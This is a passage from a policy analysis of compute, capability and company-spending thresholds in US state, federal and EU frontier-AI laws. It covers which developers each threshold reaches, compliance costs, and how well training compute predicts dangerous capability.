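None of these texts had become law by the start of December. The FRONTIER Act went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science, Space, and Technology Committee the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no further action as of September. The bill had five original cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*.

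Anthropic was still revising its draft and had promised to rewrite the part on state laws, whose wording it conceded was "not precise enough" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Sacks was still attacking the 10^25 figure on November 30. Bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, so Obernolte and Trahan would have to introduce theirs again.

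## The case against size thresholds: capability, use and company-level tests

Anthropic and Sacks disagree about where Congress should set a compute threshold. Other critics object to sorting models by size at all. They would rather regulate how people use AI, the abilities that tests find in a model, or the companies that spend the most on research.

### Regulating use

Governor Newsom made the best-known argument against size thresholds when he vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. In his veto message, he contrasted a threshold based on cost and computation with an approach that would "evaluate the system's actual risks regardless of these factors" (Newsom, 2024).

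He thought the bill could give the public "a false sense of security" because it regulated only the largest and most expensive models, while smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous or more so. He also thought it would burden harmless uses of large models, since it applied regardless of whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data.

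Suppose a water company lets a small specialised model control its pumps, while an advertising agency uses a frontier model to write slogans. SB 1047 would have regulated the developer of the frontier model and nobody in the first case, though only the pump controller could cut off a city's water. A law based on use would instead cover the pump controller and not the slogan writing. It would also place the duty on the company that knows how the model is being used, which the developer of a general-purpose model often doesn't. Ansari, who still finds compute useful for picking out powerful models, points out that a compute threshold does not govern what happens after training.

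Several states already regulate by use. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn describe Colorado's 2024 law, which treats a system as "high-risk" if it makes, or is a substantial factor in, a decision with a material effect on someone's access to education, work, credit, healthcare, housing or a few other services. A bank's credit-scoring model can meet that description even if it took very little compute to train. Newsom also said he had signed more than a dozen bills on specific, known AI risks in the previous 30 days.

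Senator Wiener complained in a press release, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, that Newsom had criticised the bill in his veto message both for not going far enough and for going too far. But those criticisms are compatible, because a threshold can both miss dangerous models and catch harmless ones.

Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, published the month after the veto, gave a fuller answer. It conceded that compute thresholds are a poor tool against racial bias or fake sexual images, which small models can produce. But SB 1047, it argued, was aimed at abilities that no model yet had but one might soon acquire, such as giving an amateur real help with a biological weapon. The most capable language models had consistently been the ones trained with the most compute, so such abilities would probably appear in those models first. A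 compute threshold would determine which models to test, and any restrictions would depend on the results. If a whole generation of models proved harmless, legislators could raise the threshold.

Transformer argued that without such a filter, somebody would have to run expensive tests on every new model, including thousands that obviously posed no danger, and that this would hurt start-ups most.

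The "first filter" description fits SB 1047 fairly well. The bill would have banned the release of a model above its thresholds only if the model posed an unreasonable risk. But before training began, every developer above the thresholds would have needed a safety plan, protection against theft and a way to shut the model down. The Assembly had removed an earlier exemption for models that were large but harmless.

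The filter argument answers Newsom's complaint about large models better than his complaint about small ones. A frontier model that writes slogans for one customer may help another plan a cyberattack, so its developer cannot cite the harmless use as proof that the model is safe. Mowshowitz objected in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that restrictions on use cannot be enforced against users, let alone against the systems themselves. But the filter leaves small specialised models untested. SB 1047 did not copy the much lower threshold that Biden's executive order had set for models trained mainly on biological data. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of leading AI companies, suggests that a regime could have several alternative triggers, one for general ability and others for particular kinds of risk.

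Rules on use can also reach much further than lawmakers intend. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of a Texas bill, HB 1709. It would have required companies, except small businesses, to write risk plans and impact assessments for AI systems that materially affected people's access to jobs or services. The bill defined "decision" so broadly that an employer who advertised a job on social media might have needed an assessment, because the site's algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. Yet it would have done little about a model that learns during training to deceive people. The companies using such a model usually can't detect the problem and may be its victims.

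SB 53, which Newsom signed a year after the veto, keeps the vetoed bill's compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP and has no test based on use or setting. Its closest response to his concern about small models is a clause that encourages but does not require frontier developers to report serious incidents involving their models below the threshold.

Use-based rules have developed in laws separate from those on frontier AI. The Center for Data Innovation supports this division. It thinks rules on discrimination and surveillance should apply to how people use AI, while frontier laws should cover only models with exceptional capabilities.

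### Regulating measured capability

Newsom asked for an evidence-based framework, and the experts he commissioned delivered their report in June 2025. In its chapter on thresholds, Bommasani and colleagues distinguish four types and compare each with a rule from another field.

| What the threshold measures | Example for AI | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Number of employees | Firms with at most 10 employees are partly exempt from keeping logs of work injuries |
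| The cost of development | Training compute | Some kinds of plant need a permit if they can emit 100 tons of a regulated pollutant a year |
| The model | Score on a test of finding software vulnerabilities | Parts of children's products may contain at most 100 parts per million of lead |
| The model's impact | Number of commercial users | EU online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users have extra duties |

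They recommend starting from the purpose of the law. If legislators want to stop people misusing a dangerous ability, they should look at models' scores on tests of that ability. If they want to encourage start-ups, they can exempt companies with few employees or little revenue. If they worry about disruption to society, they can count users.

The lead rule shows the appeal of measuring capability. A toy inspector measures the lead in a toy, regardless of how much electricity the factory used. Similarly, a test of whether a model can help design a pathogen gives the same result however the developer built the model. A law based on such a test could cover a distilled model without anyone having to trace the compute behind it. It could also exempt a very large model that has no dangerous abilities.

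Bommasani and colleagues conclude that legislators should not rely on training compute alone. If they use it at all, it may work best as an initial filter that is easy to apply. They object, among other things, that different kinds of model need very different amounts of compute, and that the total does not reflect how developers distribute a model or how widely people adopt it. These objections would apply even if compute closely tracked dangerous capability, which is an empirical question.

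The working group published a draft in March 2025 and received more than 60 responses. Some respondents called compute thresholds necessary, while others wanted the report to reject them more firmly. The final version strengthened the criticism of relying on compute alone. Arnold and Bernardo (2025) of the Institute for Law & AI, in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, had asked for using compute to select models and capability tests to make up for compute's limitations. They also suggested exempting a model if, after months in use, it had not materially contributed to the risk in question.

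In August 2026 the Center for Data Innovation proposed that Congress direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that works on AI testing, to define frontier models by their dangerous capabilities. The federal body would consult companies and update the definition regularly. The Center for Data Innovation cites Epoch AI's projection that about 30 notable models will exceed 10^26 FLOP by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, although legislators meant to regulate only a handful. A single federal definition would also keep the states' definitions from diverging.

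The proposal leaves the federal centre to choose between a fixed score and a standard that moves with the frontier. Suppose the best model of 2026 scores 60 on a test of biological weapons knowledge, and two years later the best model scores 90 and fifty developers have models that score 60. A fixed threshold of 60 would cover all fifty developers, which is the kind of growth the proposal was meant to prevent. A definition limited to models near the frontier would exempt them, even though their models can do everything that made the 2026 model worrying. The Center for Data Innovation wants the category to stay small and to follow the risk, but these aims conflict once dangerous abilities spread.

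Test results also come too late for duties that apply before or during training. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that dangerous abilities and tendencies are likely to arise during training, when they are hardest to measure.

Developers can also dispute the results. Reasoning models do better with more time, so a model might score 40 percent on a test with a minute per question and 60 percent with an hour. If the legal threshold is 50 percent, whether the law applies depends on the time limit the tester chooses. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has settled which evaluations are trustworthy enough. They hope that testing by the American and British government institutes, together with the companies' own safety frameworks, will lead to some agreement.

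A capability threshold can discourage testing. If a developer has duties only once it has found a dangerous ability, it has a reason not to look. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider this especially harmful because the public depends on the large developers for most of what it knows about these risks. A legislature can prevent this by making tests compulsory, but then it has to say who must run them before anyone knows which models are dangerous. This is the best argument for keeping a simpler threshold, based on compute or some measure of the company, to decide who must test.

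Enacted laws have mostly given capability this second role. The AI Act comes closest to a capability-based definition, although it uses compute to presume capability. SB 53 uses capability only after other criteria have determined who must comply. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added capability thresholds to the bill in July 2025, citing the working group's recommendations. The September text requires a large frontier developer's safety framework to describe how the developer defines and assesses thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and what safeguards it applies as a result.

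The developer chooses those thresholds. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the bill prescribes no particular standards for what developers disclose. Two developers with equally capable models could therefore set different thresholds, take different precautions and both comply. This lets legislators avoid arguing over tests they are poorly equipped to judge, but it also lets a developer set a lenient threshold, as long as it publishes and follows it.

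### Regulating the company

On July 7, 2025, three weeks after the California report, the policy writer Dean Ball, who later joined the White House science office, and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed regulating the large companies that develop frontier AI. The law would cover those companies' activities as a whole, instead of singling out the models that legislators consider dangerous enough to regulate.

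Their sample text covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on certain AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or who plans to do so in the current one. It counts only work on broadly trained models meant to perform a wide range of intellectual tasks at a level comparable to or above typical human cognition. They offer the figure as an illustration and say legislators could count only spending on compute, or combine several measures. Anthropic used the same amount as one of its examples on the same day.

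Hypothetical developers illustrate the difference from a per-model test, assuming Heim and Koessler's price of about $70 million for 10^26 FLOP.

| Developer | SB 53 | $1 billion research test |
|---|---|---|
| Spends $1.2 billion a year on research and trains twenty models with 5 × 10^25 FLOP each | No duties | Covered |
| Spends $3 billion a year, trains one model with 10^27 FLOP and sells nothing | Lighter duties | Covered |
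| Start-up that spends $300 million a year and trains one model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP | Lighter duties | Not covered |
| Retailer with $20 billion in sales that spends $100 million on AI and trains one model with 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP | Full duties | Not covered |

A test based on a company's spending avoids many of the accounting problems of a compute test. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a developer should count operations twice if a training run fails and has to restart from an earlier point. They also ask what happens if a regulated model helps to discover a more efficient design, which the developer then uses to train a successor below the compute threshold. A legislature with a compute test has to answer such questions and keep revising the answers. Under a spending test, the successor's developer is covered anyway because of what it spends.

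A company-level test also avoids having to decide when a modified model becomes a new one. SB 53 requires a report with each new or "substantially modified" frontier model, and large developers must explain in their frameworks how they interpret that phrase. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead have developers report at regular intervals on any major new abilities or dangerous tendencies in their systems, and between those dates when they made a decision likely to substantially increase capability or the risk of severe harm.

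More importantly, a company test can cover dangers that don't come from any one large model. A foreign government might steal the design of a better training method, or an employee might sabotage a laboratory's security systems. A developer might run hundreds of small models together on one task. It might also own a capable autonomous model with no knowledge of pathogens and a weaker model with that knowledge, and the two could be more dangerous together than apart. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks, which the United States regulates largely as institutions because a failure in a bank's procedures can suddenly make a safe product risky. Regulators can approve medicines individually, by contrast, because a medicine rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory.

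The California report, by Bommasani and colleagues, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about company thresholds. It called generic company thresholds "generally undesirable given the current AI landscape" because they can miss small but influential developers and catch large firms that are only experimenting with AI. It notes that even OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI may look small by conventional measures such as head count.

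These doubts apply only partly to Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal. The report warned against customary company measures that ignore the specifics of the AI industry, but the proposal measures spending on frontier research, which reflects those specifics. This test exempts the retailer in the table and covers a laboratory with few employees and an enormous budget.

Efficient small developers remain a problem. A $1 billion test would miss a laboratory that matched last year's best models while spending $200 million a year. A compute test might miss it too, but could cover it if the laboratory trained one very large model. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their approach would be inadequate if models well behind the frontier could help many people build biological weapons, and they say they have no very good answer to this. They argue that the leading companies would still need rules of their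 own, because the most advanced systems would pose new or greater dangers.

Outsiders would also find it hard to check a private laboratory's research budget, and harder still to check its plans for the year. The annual limit would miss a laboratory that spent $900 million a year for three years, even though its 36-month total of $2.7 billion would easily exceed the FRONTIER Act's spending threshold for large developers.

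Companies might also try to evade a company-level test by dividing their research among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators have long experience with such tactics, and that evasion would be obvious in an industry with so few leading firms. SB 53's rule on affiliates already prevents the simplest version of this tactic.

### What California took from the report

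SB 53's findings state that the working group "recommended sound principles", and the Assembly's privacy committee presented the bill as an attempt to implement them. The bill's thresholds followed the group's report only in part.

After the report came out, legislators kept the bill's compute threshold and added the revenue test. The full duties therefore apply only to developers that meet both tests, which fits the report's advice not to rely on compute alone. But compute alone still decides who has the lighter duties, and total company revenue is the kind of generic measure the report had warned about. The report allows such a measure where a law is meant to encourage start-ups, and the committee added the revenue test to protect them.

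The bill's supporters emphasised other parts of the report. In an August support letter, Encode (2025) cited the Attorney General's power to update the definition of a large developer, a power that legislators removed a few weeks later. Encode also promised in August that the bill would impose "no burden on smaller companies". But at the September hearing, Encode's Adam Billen said that the new transparency duties for small developers brought the bill closer to the working group's recommendations (CalMatters transcript).

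California, New York and Illinois did not adopt Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending test. But Ball and Ramakrishnan had also described a compromise, in which a compute threshold decides which developers are covered and the duties then apply to the whole company. California's SB 53 does this to a limited extent. The frameworks it requires must address internal governance and the security of unreleased models, and its whistleblower rules protect staff who report dangers from any of the developer's models. Most of its other duties, however, concern only models above 10^26 FLOP, so a developer's framework need not cover a group of smaller models working together.

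The FRONTIER Act is closer to their idea, because its upper tiers combine the compute threshold with spending on AI. The executive branch is considering a self-regulatory organisation for AI, according to a 2026 article in Lawfare. The organisation's rules would legally bind every frontier developer, and developers could appeal to a supervising agency and then to a federal court. The government would still need a test for who counts as a frontier developer.

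## Which companies each threshold covers, and what compliance costs them

The thresholds are public, but developers seldom publish the compute totals that regulators would compare with them, so outsiders have to infer which companies a law covers from benchmark scores, chip counts and executives' remarks about cost.

### Models above 10^25 FLOP

A list Epoch AI last updated in June 2025 contains 33 publicly disclosed models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP. They came from 12 developers, as Rijo notes in *Explaining frontier model* (2026). OpenAI had eight, Google six and Anthropic five. Meta, Mistral, xAI, the American start-up Inflection and the Chinese company Zhipu had two each, while ByteDance, Huawei, Nvidia and the Saudi oil company Aramco had one each. Developers have released many large models since then, so the current total must be well above 33.

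Epoch AI rates only nine of the 33 estimates as high-precision. Most of those nine are based on a known number of parameters and training tokens, as for Llama 3.1 405B. Another 14 are low-precision and ten are speculative. The estimate for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, is based on the company's comment that training cost "a few tens of millions of dollars", which Epoch AI converts to a range of 1.1 × 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP.

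When a developer has disclosed almost nothing about a model, Epoch AI often estimates its compute from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits a curve relating compute to score, using models whose compute is known, and reads off how much compute would produce the undisclosed model's score. It then takes the median across benchmarks as its estimate. When Epoch tested the method on models whose compute it already knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B took 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, but the method gave 1.5 × 10^25, which would have incorrectly put the model above the EU's threshold.

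An error of that size could remove several models from the list. Epoch AI estimates that Mistral Large took 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train, based on the reported training cost and a cloud company's chip prices. Mistral therefore probably crossed the threshold, but only barely, two months after negotiators agreed on it. The list could also be missing models. Epoch AI names 22 others that it believes are below 10^25 FLOP, though it cannot rule out that they are above it.

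### Models above 10^26 FLOP

Only two models on the June 2025 list appear to exceed California's threshold. Grok 3 clearly does, at 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP. Claude Opus 4 may, but Epoch AI's figure of 1.5 × 10^26 is a guess, and its range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 extends below the threshold. By September 2026, the largest training run known to Epoch AI was Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26.

Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* states that no current model meets the threshold, which it places several orders of magnitude above current training runs. That is wrong, since xAI's Grok 3 met the threshold and was released seven months before Newsom signed SB 53. The article also estimates that the law covers five to eight companies, and names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. This estimate is hard to reconcile with the claim that no model meets the threshold, because SB 53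 covers only developers that have at least begun to train such a model.

### The projection of 200 models by 2030

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gives a median projection of about 10 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by 2026, 30 by the start of 2027, 80 by 2028 and over 200 by the start of 2030. A model is "notable" if it advances the state of the art, attracts many citations or users, costs a great deal to train or is historically important.

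The projection starts with the size of the largest training run each year. Epoch AI calculates this by multiplying the money spent on the computing cluster by the operations per second that a dollar of hardware delivers and by the length of the run. In the median case, spending roughly triples every year, hardware performance per dollar improves by a factor of 1.3, and runs get about 13 percent longer. Together, these increase compute about 4.4-fold a year, close to the 4.6-fold annual growth that the group assumes.

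It then estimates how compute is spread among models below the largest, using the pattern of 2010 to 2024, when a few models each year used nearly as much compute as the largest and many used far less. It assumes that the number of notable models grows by 18 percent a year, to 162 in 2030, draws that many at random from the historical pattern, and counts those above the threshold.

The projection varies widely with its assumptions. If investment levels off once companies finish the clusters they are already building, it gives about 10 models by 2027 and 61 by 2030. If investors put large sums into AI and many companies share the money, it gives 80 and 528. Basing the projection on one unusual year instead of the whole historical period can also change the count by a factor of two.

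The projection's accuracy is hard to judge. If the largest training run had grown 4.6-fold a year from Grok 3's 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP in February 2025, it would have reached about 5 × 10^27 FLOP by September 2026. The largest run on public record at that point was a tenth of that size. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* attributes this partly to big companies putting much of their compute into experiments to find more efficient training methods. Grok 4, pretrained on more data than any other model at the time, was not markedly better than smaller rivals such as GPT-5.

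Secrecy is another possible reason, since a shortage of chips isn't one. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity grew about 17-fold in two years, to the equivalent of 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025. At 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second each, those chips would perform 10^26 operations in under two days. OpenAI needs much of this capacity to answer its users and run experiments, but a tenth of it could still perform 10^26 operations in about 17 days.

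If Sacks is right that leading models now take about 10^27 FLOP, the projection may be roughly right, with public data lagging behind. Compared with the documented models alone, it was much too high.

### Counting models, developers or distance from the frontier

Forecasts like the one by the European Commission's experts, which ranged from 25 to about 2,000 models, depend partly on what the forecaster counts. Epoch AI leaves out models that aren't notable. This changes the count little near the frontier, where nearly every model is notable, but a lot at lower thresholds. In 2025 it knew of at least 324 models that were likely above the EU's lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP, and only 156 of them were notable. It also counts DeepSeek-V3 and R1, the reasoning model DeepSeek built on it, as one model. A law that counted each released version separately would cover more models.

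A count of models also overstates the number of companies. The 33 models of June 2025 averaged just under three per developer. At that ratio, 30 models above 10^26 FLOP would mean about 11 developers, and 235 models, the median estimate for 2030, would mean about 85. These estimates are rough because latecomers may train only one such model each. But 85 companies is far more than the handful legislators had in mind, and under SB 53 many would presumably have the lighter duties.

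The counts are very different if a law covers only models trained with nearly as much compute as the largest run at the time. Epoch AI's median scenario has 11 notable models in 2030 with more than a tenth of the compute of that year's largest run, and its other two scenarios have 3 and 56. The median figure grows by only 11 percent a year, so a threshold set at a tenth of the largest run would keep a regulator's workload fairly steady. Applying it would require knowing how large that run was, however, and xAI is the only leading developer with a firm published estimate above 10^26.

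### Twelve developers against four tests

The estimates below are Epoch AI's from June 2025, except that Grok 4's dates from September 2026 and DeepSeek-V3's is based on the company's December 2024 technical report. "Probably" means that the evidence suggests an answer but no firm figure confirms it. The last column uses the conditions in Anthropic's June 2026 framework, which are 10^25 FLOP and either $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending a year.

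| Developer | Model and estimated FLOP | 10^25 (EU) | 10^26 | 10^26 and $500 million in revenue | 10^25 and revenue or research spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.5, 6.4 × 10^25 | Yes | Probably | Probably | Yes |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4, 1.5 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes, by its own account | Yes, by its own account | Yes |
| Google | Gemini 1.0 Ultra, 5 × 10^25 | Yes | Probably | Probably | Yes |
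| Meta | Llama 3.1 405B, 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes | Unknown | Unknown | Yes |
| xAI | Grok 4, 5 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | None listed | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Amazon | None listed | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Mistral | Mistral Large 2, 2.1 × 10^25 | Probably | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3, 3.3 × 10^24 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
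| Alibaba | Qwen2.5 72B, 7.9 × 10^24 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Safe Superintelligence | None listed | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Thinking Machines | None listed | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

For the large corporations, any uncertainty about coverage concerns compute. Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Alibaba easily pass all the monetary thresholds. xAI, now part of SpaceX, passes California's revenue test through its affiliates if not by itself, and given its data centres, it is safe to assume that it spends more than $1 billion on research. It is also unclear whether Mistral, DeepSeek and the two American start-ups at the bottom of the table pass the monetary thresholds.

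OpenAI is rated "probably" over the 10^26 threshold because a guide by SB 53's supporters lists the company as publicly known to have passed it, but Epoch AI's best estimate for GPT-4.5 is below it. Google is also rated "probably" because its recent models compete with OpenAI's and Anthropic's, but Epoch AI had no numerical estimate for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Microsoft is the most surprising company that Brookings lists as covered by SB 53. Epoch AI exhaustively reviewed Microsoft's releases and, as of June 2025, listed none above even 10^25 FLOP. Microsoft may have trained larger models since then, but selling access to OpenAI's models would not by itself make it a frontier developer.

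### Who considers itself covered

Shortly before SB 53 took effect in January 2026, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework and said it would use the document to comply with the law. California requires such a document only from large frontier developers, so Anthropic in effect acknowledged that it exceeds both the compute and revenue thresholds. This is better evidence than Epoch AI's speculative estimate for Claude Opus 4.

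A company's signature on the EU's code of practice is weaker evidence that it has a model with systemic risk. The code is a voluntary way to show compliance with the AI Act, and the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. It also lists small firms such as Pleias and LINAGORA, which are unlikely to have trained models at 10^25 FLOP. Two of the code's three chapters, on transparency and copyright, are meant for all providers of general-purpose models, so the signatures of Amazon and Microsoft don't show that either has a model with systemic risk.

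xAI's signature tells us more, because it signed only the chapter on safety and security, which matters only to providers of models with systemic risk. Refusing to sign shows very little. Meta rejected the whole code, saying that it restricts innovation, as Kroet (2025) reported, yet Meta's own figures put Llama 3.1 405B far above the threshold.

Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August 2026. Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026) reports that the recipients were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and more than 30 other companies, and that the Commission did not publish the full list. The requests reportedly focused on systemic risk, but a company that received one doesn't necessarily have a model above the 10^25 FLOP threshold.

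The EU and the United States have relied on compute figures that developers report themselves, with no independent technical way to verify them (Ansari 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). Cloud companies' billing records could already help, because they show how many chip-hours each customer used. But each company has records only for its own customers, and these leave out developers that train in their own data centres, as several of the largest do.

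### Chinese laboratories

Epoch AI lists Zhipu's GLM-4-Plus at 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, ByteDance's Doubao-pro at 2.5 × 10^25 and Huawei's Pangu Ultra at 1.1 × 10^25, all above the EU's threshold. DeepSeek and Alibaba, the two Chinese developers best known abroad, have no documented models above it. DeepSeek-V3 used a third of that amount of compute. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B came much closer and would have crossed the threshold with about 27 percent more training text.

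These figures are old, and both companies have released newer models. DeepSeek publishes unusually detailed technical reports, so a regulator can at least calculate a total for the models they describe. No Chinese developer on Epoch AI's list had a model near 10^26 FLOP in June 2025.

No Chinese company had signed the EU code when TechInformed reported on the first signatories, and Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek, Huawei and Zhipu are not on the Commission's list of signatories. A provider that offers a general-purpose model in the EU has the same duties whether or not it signs, but one that doesn't sign has to find another way to show that it complies.

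### Laboratories with little revenue

Two real companies could come close to the earlier hypothetical examples of a laboratory that spends heavily and sells nothing. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024. Mira Murati, formerly its chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines in 2025. Both companies raised billions of dollars before they had comparable sales. Neither appears on Epoch AI's list or among the signatories of the EU code.

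With little revenue, either would have only the lighter duties in California, even above 10^26 FLOP, but the spending test in Anthropic's framework could cover it from 10^25 FLOP.

In the EU, coverage could depend on whether the laboratory releases its model. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Huxiu's analysis, by the lawyer Zhang Ying, argues that it is therefore debatable whether the Act's duties apply to a model still under internal testing, even one that poses systemic risk. The Commission plainly wants notice before release, since its guidelines expect an estimate before the main training run starts. A laboratory that intends to release its model would be unwise to ignore the guidelines, but one that plans to keep its model in-house permanently has a respectable argument that it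 isn't a provider.

### What compliance costs

The Future Society estimated in 2023, when the duties were still under negotiation, that compliance would cost at most 1.34 percent of the investment in a model.

The extra cost seems small for companies that already had safety programmes. Anthropic describes much of its SB 53 framework as an evolution of practices it has followed for years. It has had a voluntary policy on extreme risks since 2023, and it publishes long reports on its tests with each new model. Brookings writes that much of the law codifies what major companies already claim to do, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called the bill's approach "very light-touch". None of the three gives a dollar figure. Anthropic had endorsed the law, so it had a reason to present the burden as manageable.

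Anthropic tests whether its models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, among other dangers, which is costly because it takes specialists and computing time. The law adds little to this cost because Anthropic was already paying it. A newcomer without a testing programme would have to build one, so the law would cost it more. Anthropic's account therefore gives some support to the argument about fixed costs, although the company wanted the law.

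The burden of compliance costs would depend on the threshold. As an illustration, if the full duties required ten specialists at $300,000 a year each, compliance would cost $3 million a year.

| Developer just above the line for full duties | What $3 million a year amounts to |
|---|---|
| SB 53, with $500 million in annual revenue | 0.6 percent of revenue |
| FRONTIER Act's large tier, with about $333 million in annual AI spending and $17 million in revenue | 0.9 percent of AI spending, or 18 percent of revenue |
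| EU AI Act, with one model of 10^25 FLOP that cost $3 million to train in late 2026 | As much as the training run |

Under SB 53, a fixed cost of this size hardly matters, because the full duties apply only to companies with enough revenue to absorb it easily. Under the FRONTIER Act, compliance would cost a developer in the middle row nearly a fifth of its income, but that developer would already be spending about twenty times its income on AI.

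The worry about small developers is strongest in the EU, because its systemic-risk duties apply regardless of a developer's revenue or spending. Even two specialists would add a fifth to the cost of the training run in the last row. The Future Society's top figure of 1.34 percent would be only $40,000 on a $3 million investment, enough to pay one specialist for about seven weeks. That seems far too little to evaluate a model, reduce its risks and protect it from theft, so the percentage probably doesn't hold for projects this small.

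However, the small firms known to have crossed the EU's threshold, Mistral and Inflection, had each raised over $1 billion. Falling prices will likely let a start-up with little money train a model above 10^25 FLOP, but none of the 12 developers of 2025 fits that description. The Center for Data Innovation, which calls over-inclusion a compliance tax, doesn't estimate what such a company would pay.

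xAI's dealings with Brussels suggest that the heaviest duties aren't always the ones companies mind most. It accepted the chapter on safety and security, and complained that other parts of the Act and the code were "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and that the copyright rules went too far, as The Decoder reported in *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Copyright and transparency duties start at the EU's lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP, so they reach many more small developers than the systemic-risk rules do. Raising the upper threshold to 10^26 would not relieve anyone of them.

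Lily Li, a lawyer quoted by CIO Dive, called the transparency duty for developers below California's revenue line "much more circumscribed". If meeting that duty and filing incident reports took half of one specialist's time, at a cost of $150,000 a year, that would equal about 0.2 percent of the cost of a $70 million training run.

Some costs also reach companies below every threshold. Brookings reports that some venture capital investors fear higher costs for their start-ups, because safety paperwork may become a normal condition of selling software or raising money. Businesses that use frontier models may also have to change how they buy and manage them, according to CIO Dive. Legislators can't remove these costs by raising the revenue threshold, because the costs come from what customers and investors ask for.

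## How well training compute predicts dangerous capability

A compute threshold puts duties on the right developers only if their models are the ones most likely to cause serious harm. For that to be true, training with more compute has to make a model more capable in general, and a more capable model has to have more potential for harm.

### From compute to capability

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used 1,324 test scores to put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark follows this formula:

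score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how steeply scores rise with capability. The S-shaped function σ converts the result into a score between 0 and 100 percent. A model scores 50 percent when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty.

Each tenfold increase in training compute adds about the same number of points to a model's capability score, even though the formula for the score doesn't use compute. Ho and colleagues estimated that number by comparing models within each of three generations of Meta's Llama, since models of one generation share training methods and data. On average, ten times as much compute added about 0.39 points. The best available models improved by about 0.55 points a year, so the tenfold gap between the EU's and California's thresholds equals about eight months of progress.

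Because the relation is smooth, a model's general capability doesn't jump at 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP, but a particular skill can still appear quickly. Suppose a test of some dangerous skill has an α of 6 and a difficulty half a point above a model's capability. The model would score 5 percent, rising to 34 percent with ten times the training compute and 84 percent with a hundred times. This is a good reason to test models trained with much more compute than earlier, harmless ones.

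### How fast the required compute falls

Developers need less compute each year for the same capability, because they find better training methods and better data. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, studied more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. Two years contain three such halvings:

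10^26 ÷ 2 ÷ 2 ÷ 2 = 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP

A developer could therefore match a two-year-old 10^26 model while staying far below California's threshold and only just above the EU's.

Estimates that include newer models are higher. In the 2025 paper, Ho and colleagues put the decline at about sixfold a year, with a range from no decline to fiftyfold. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80 percent chance that the rate is between twofold and fiftyfold. Its figure includes gains from post-training, the training that follows pre-training. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates 16- to 60-fold a year, based only on the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached a given capability with the least compute.

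| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Compute needed after two years to match a 10^26 model |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2.8-fold | 1.25 × 10^25 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6-fold | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| Epoch AI | 10-fold | 10^24 |
| *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* | 16- to 60-fold | 3.9 × 10^23 to 2.8 × 10^22 |

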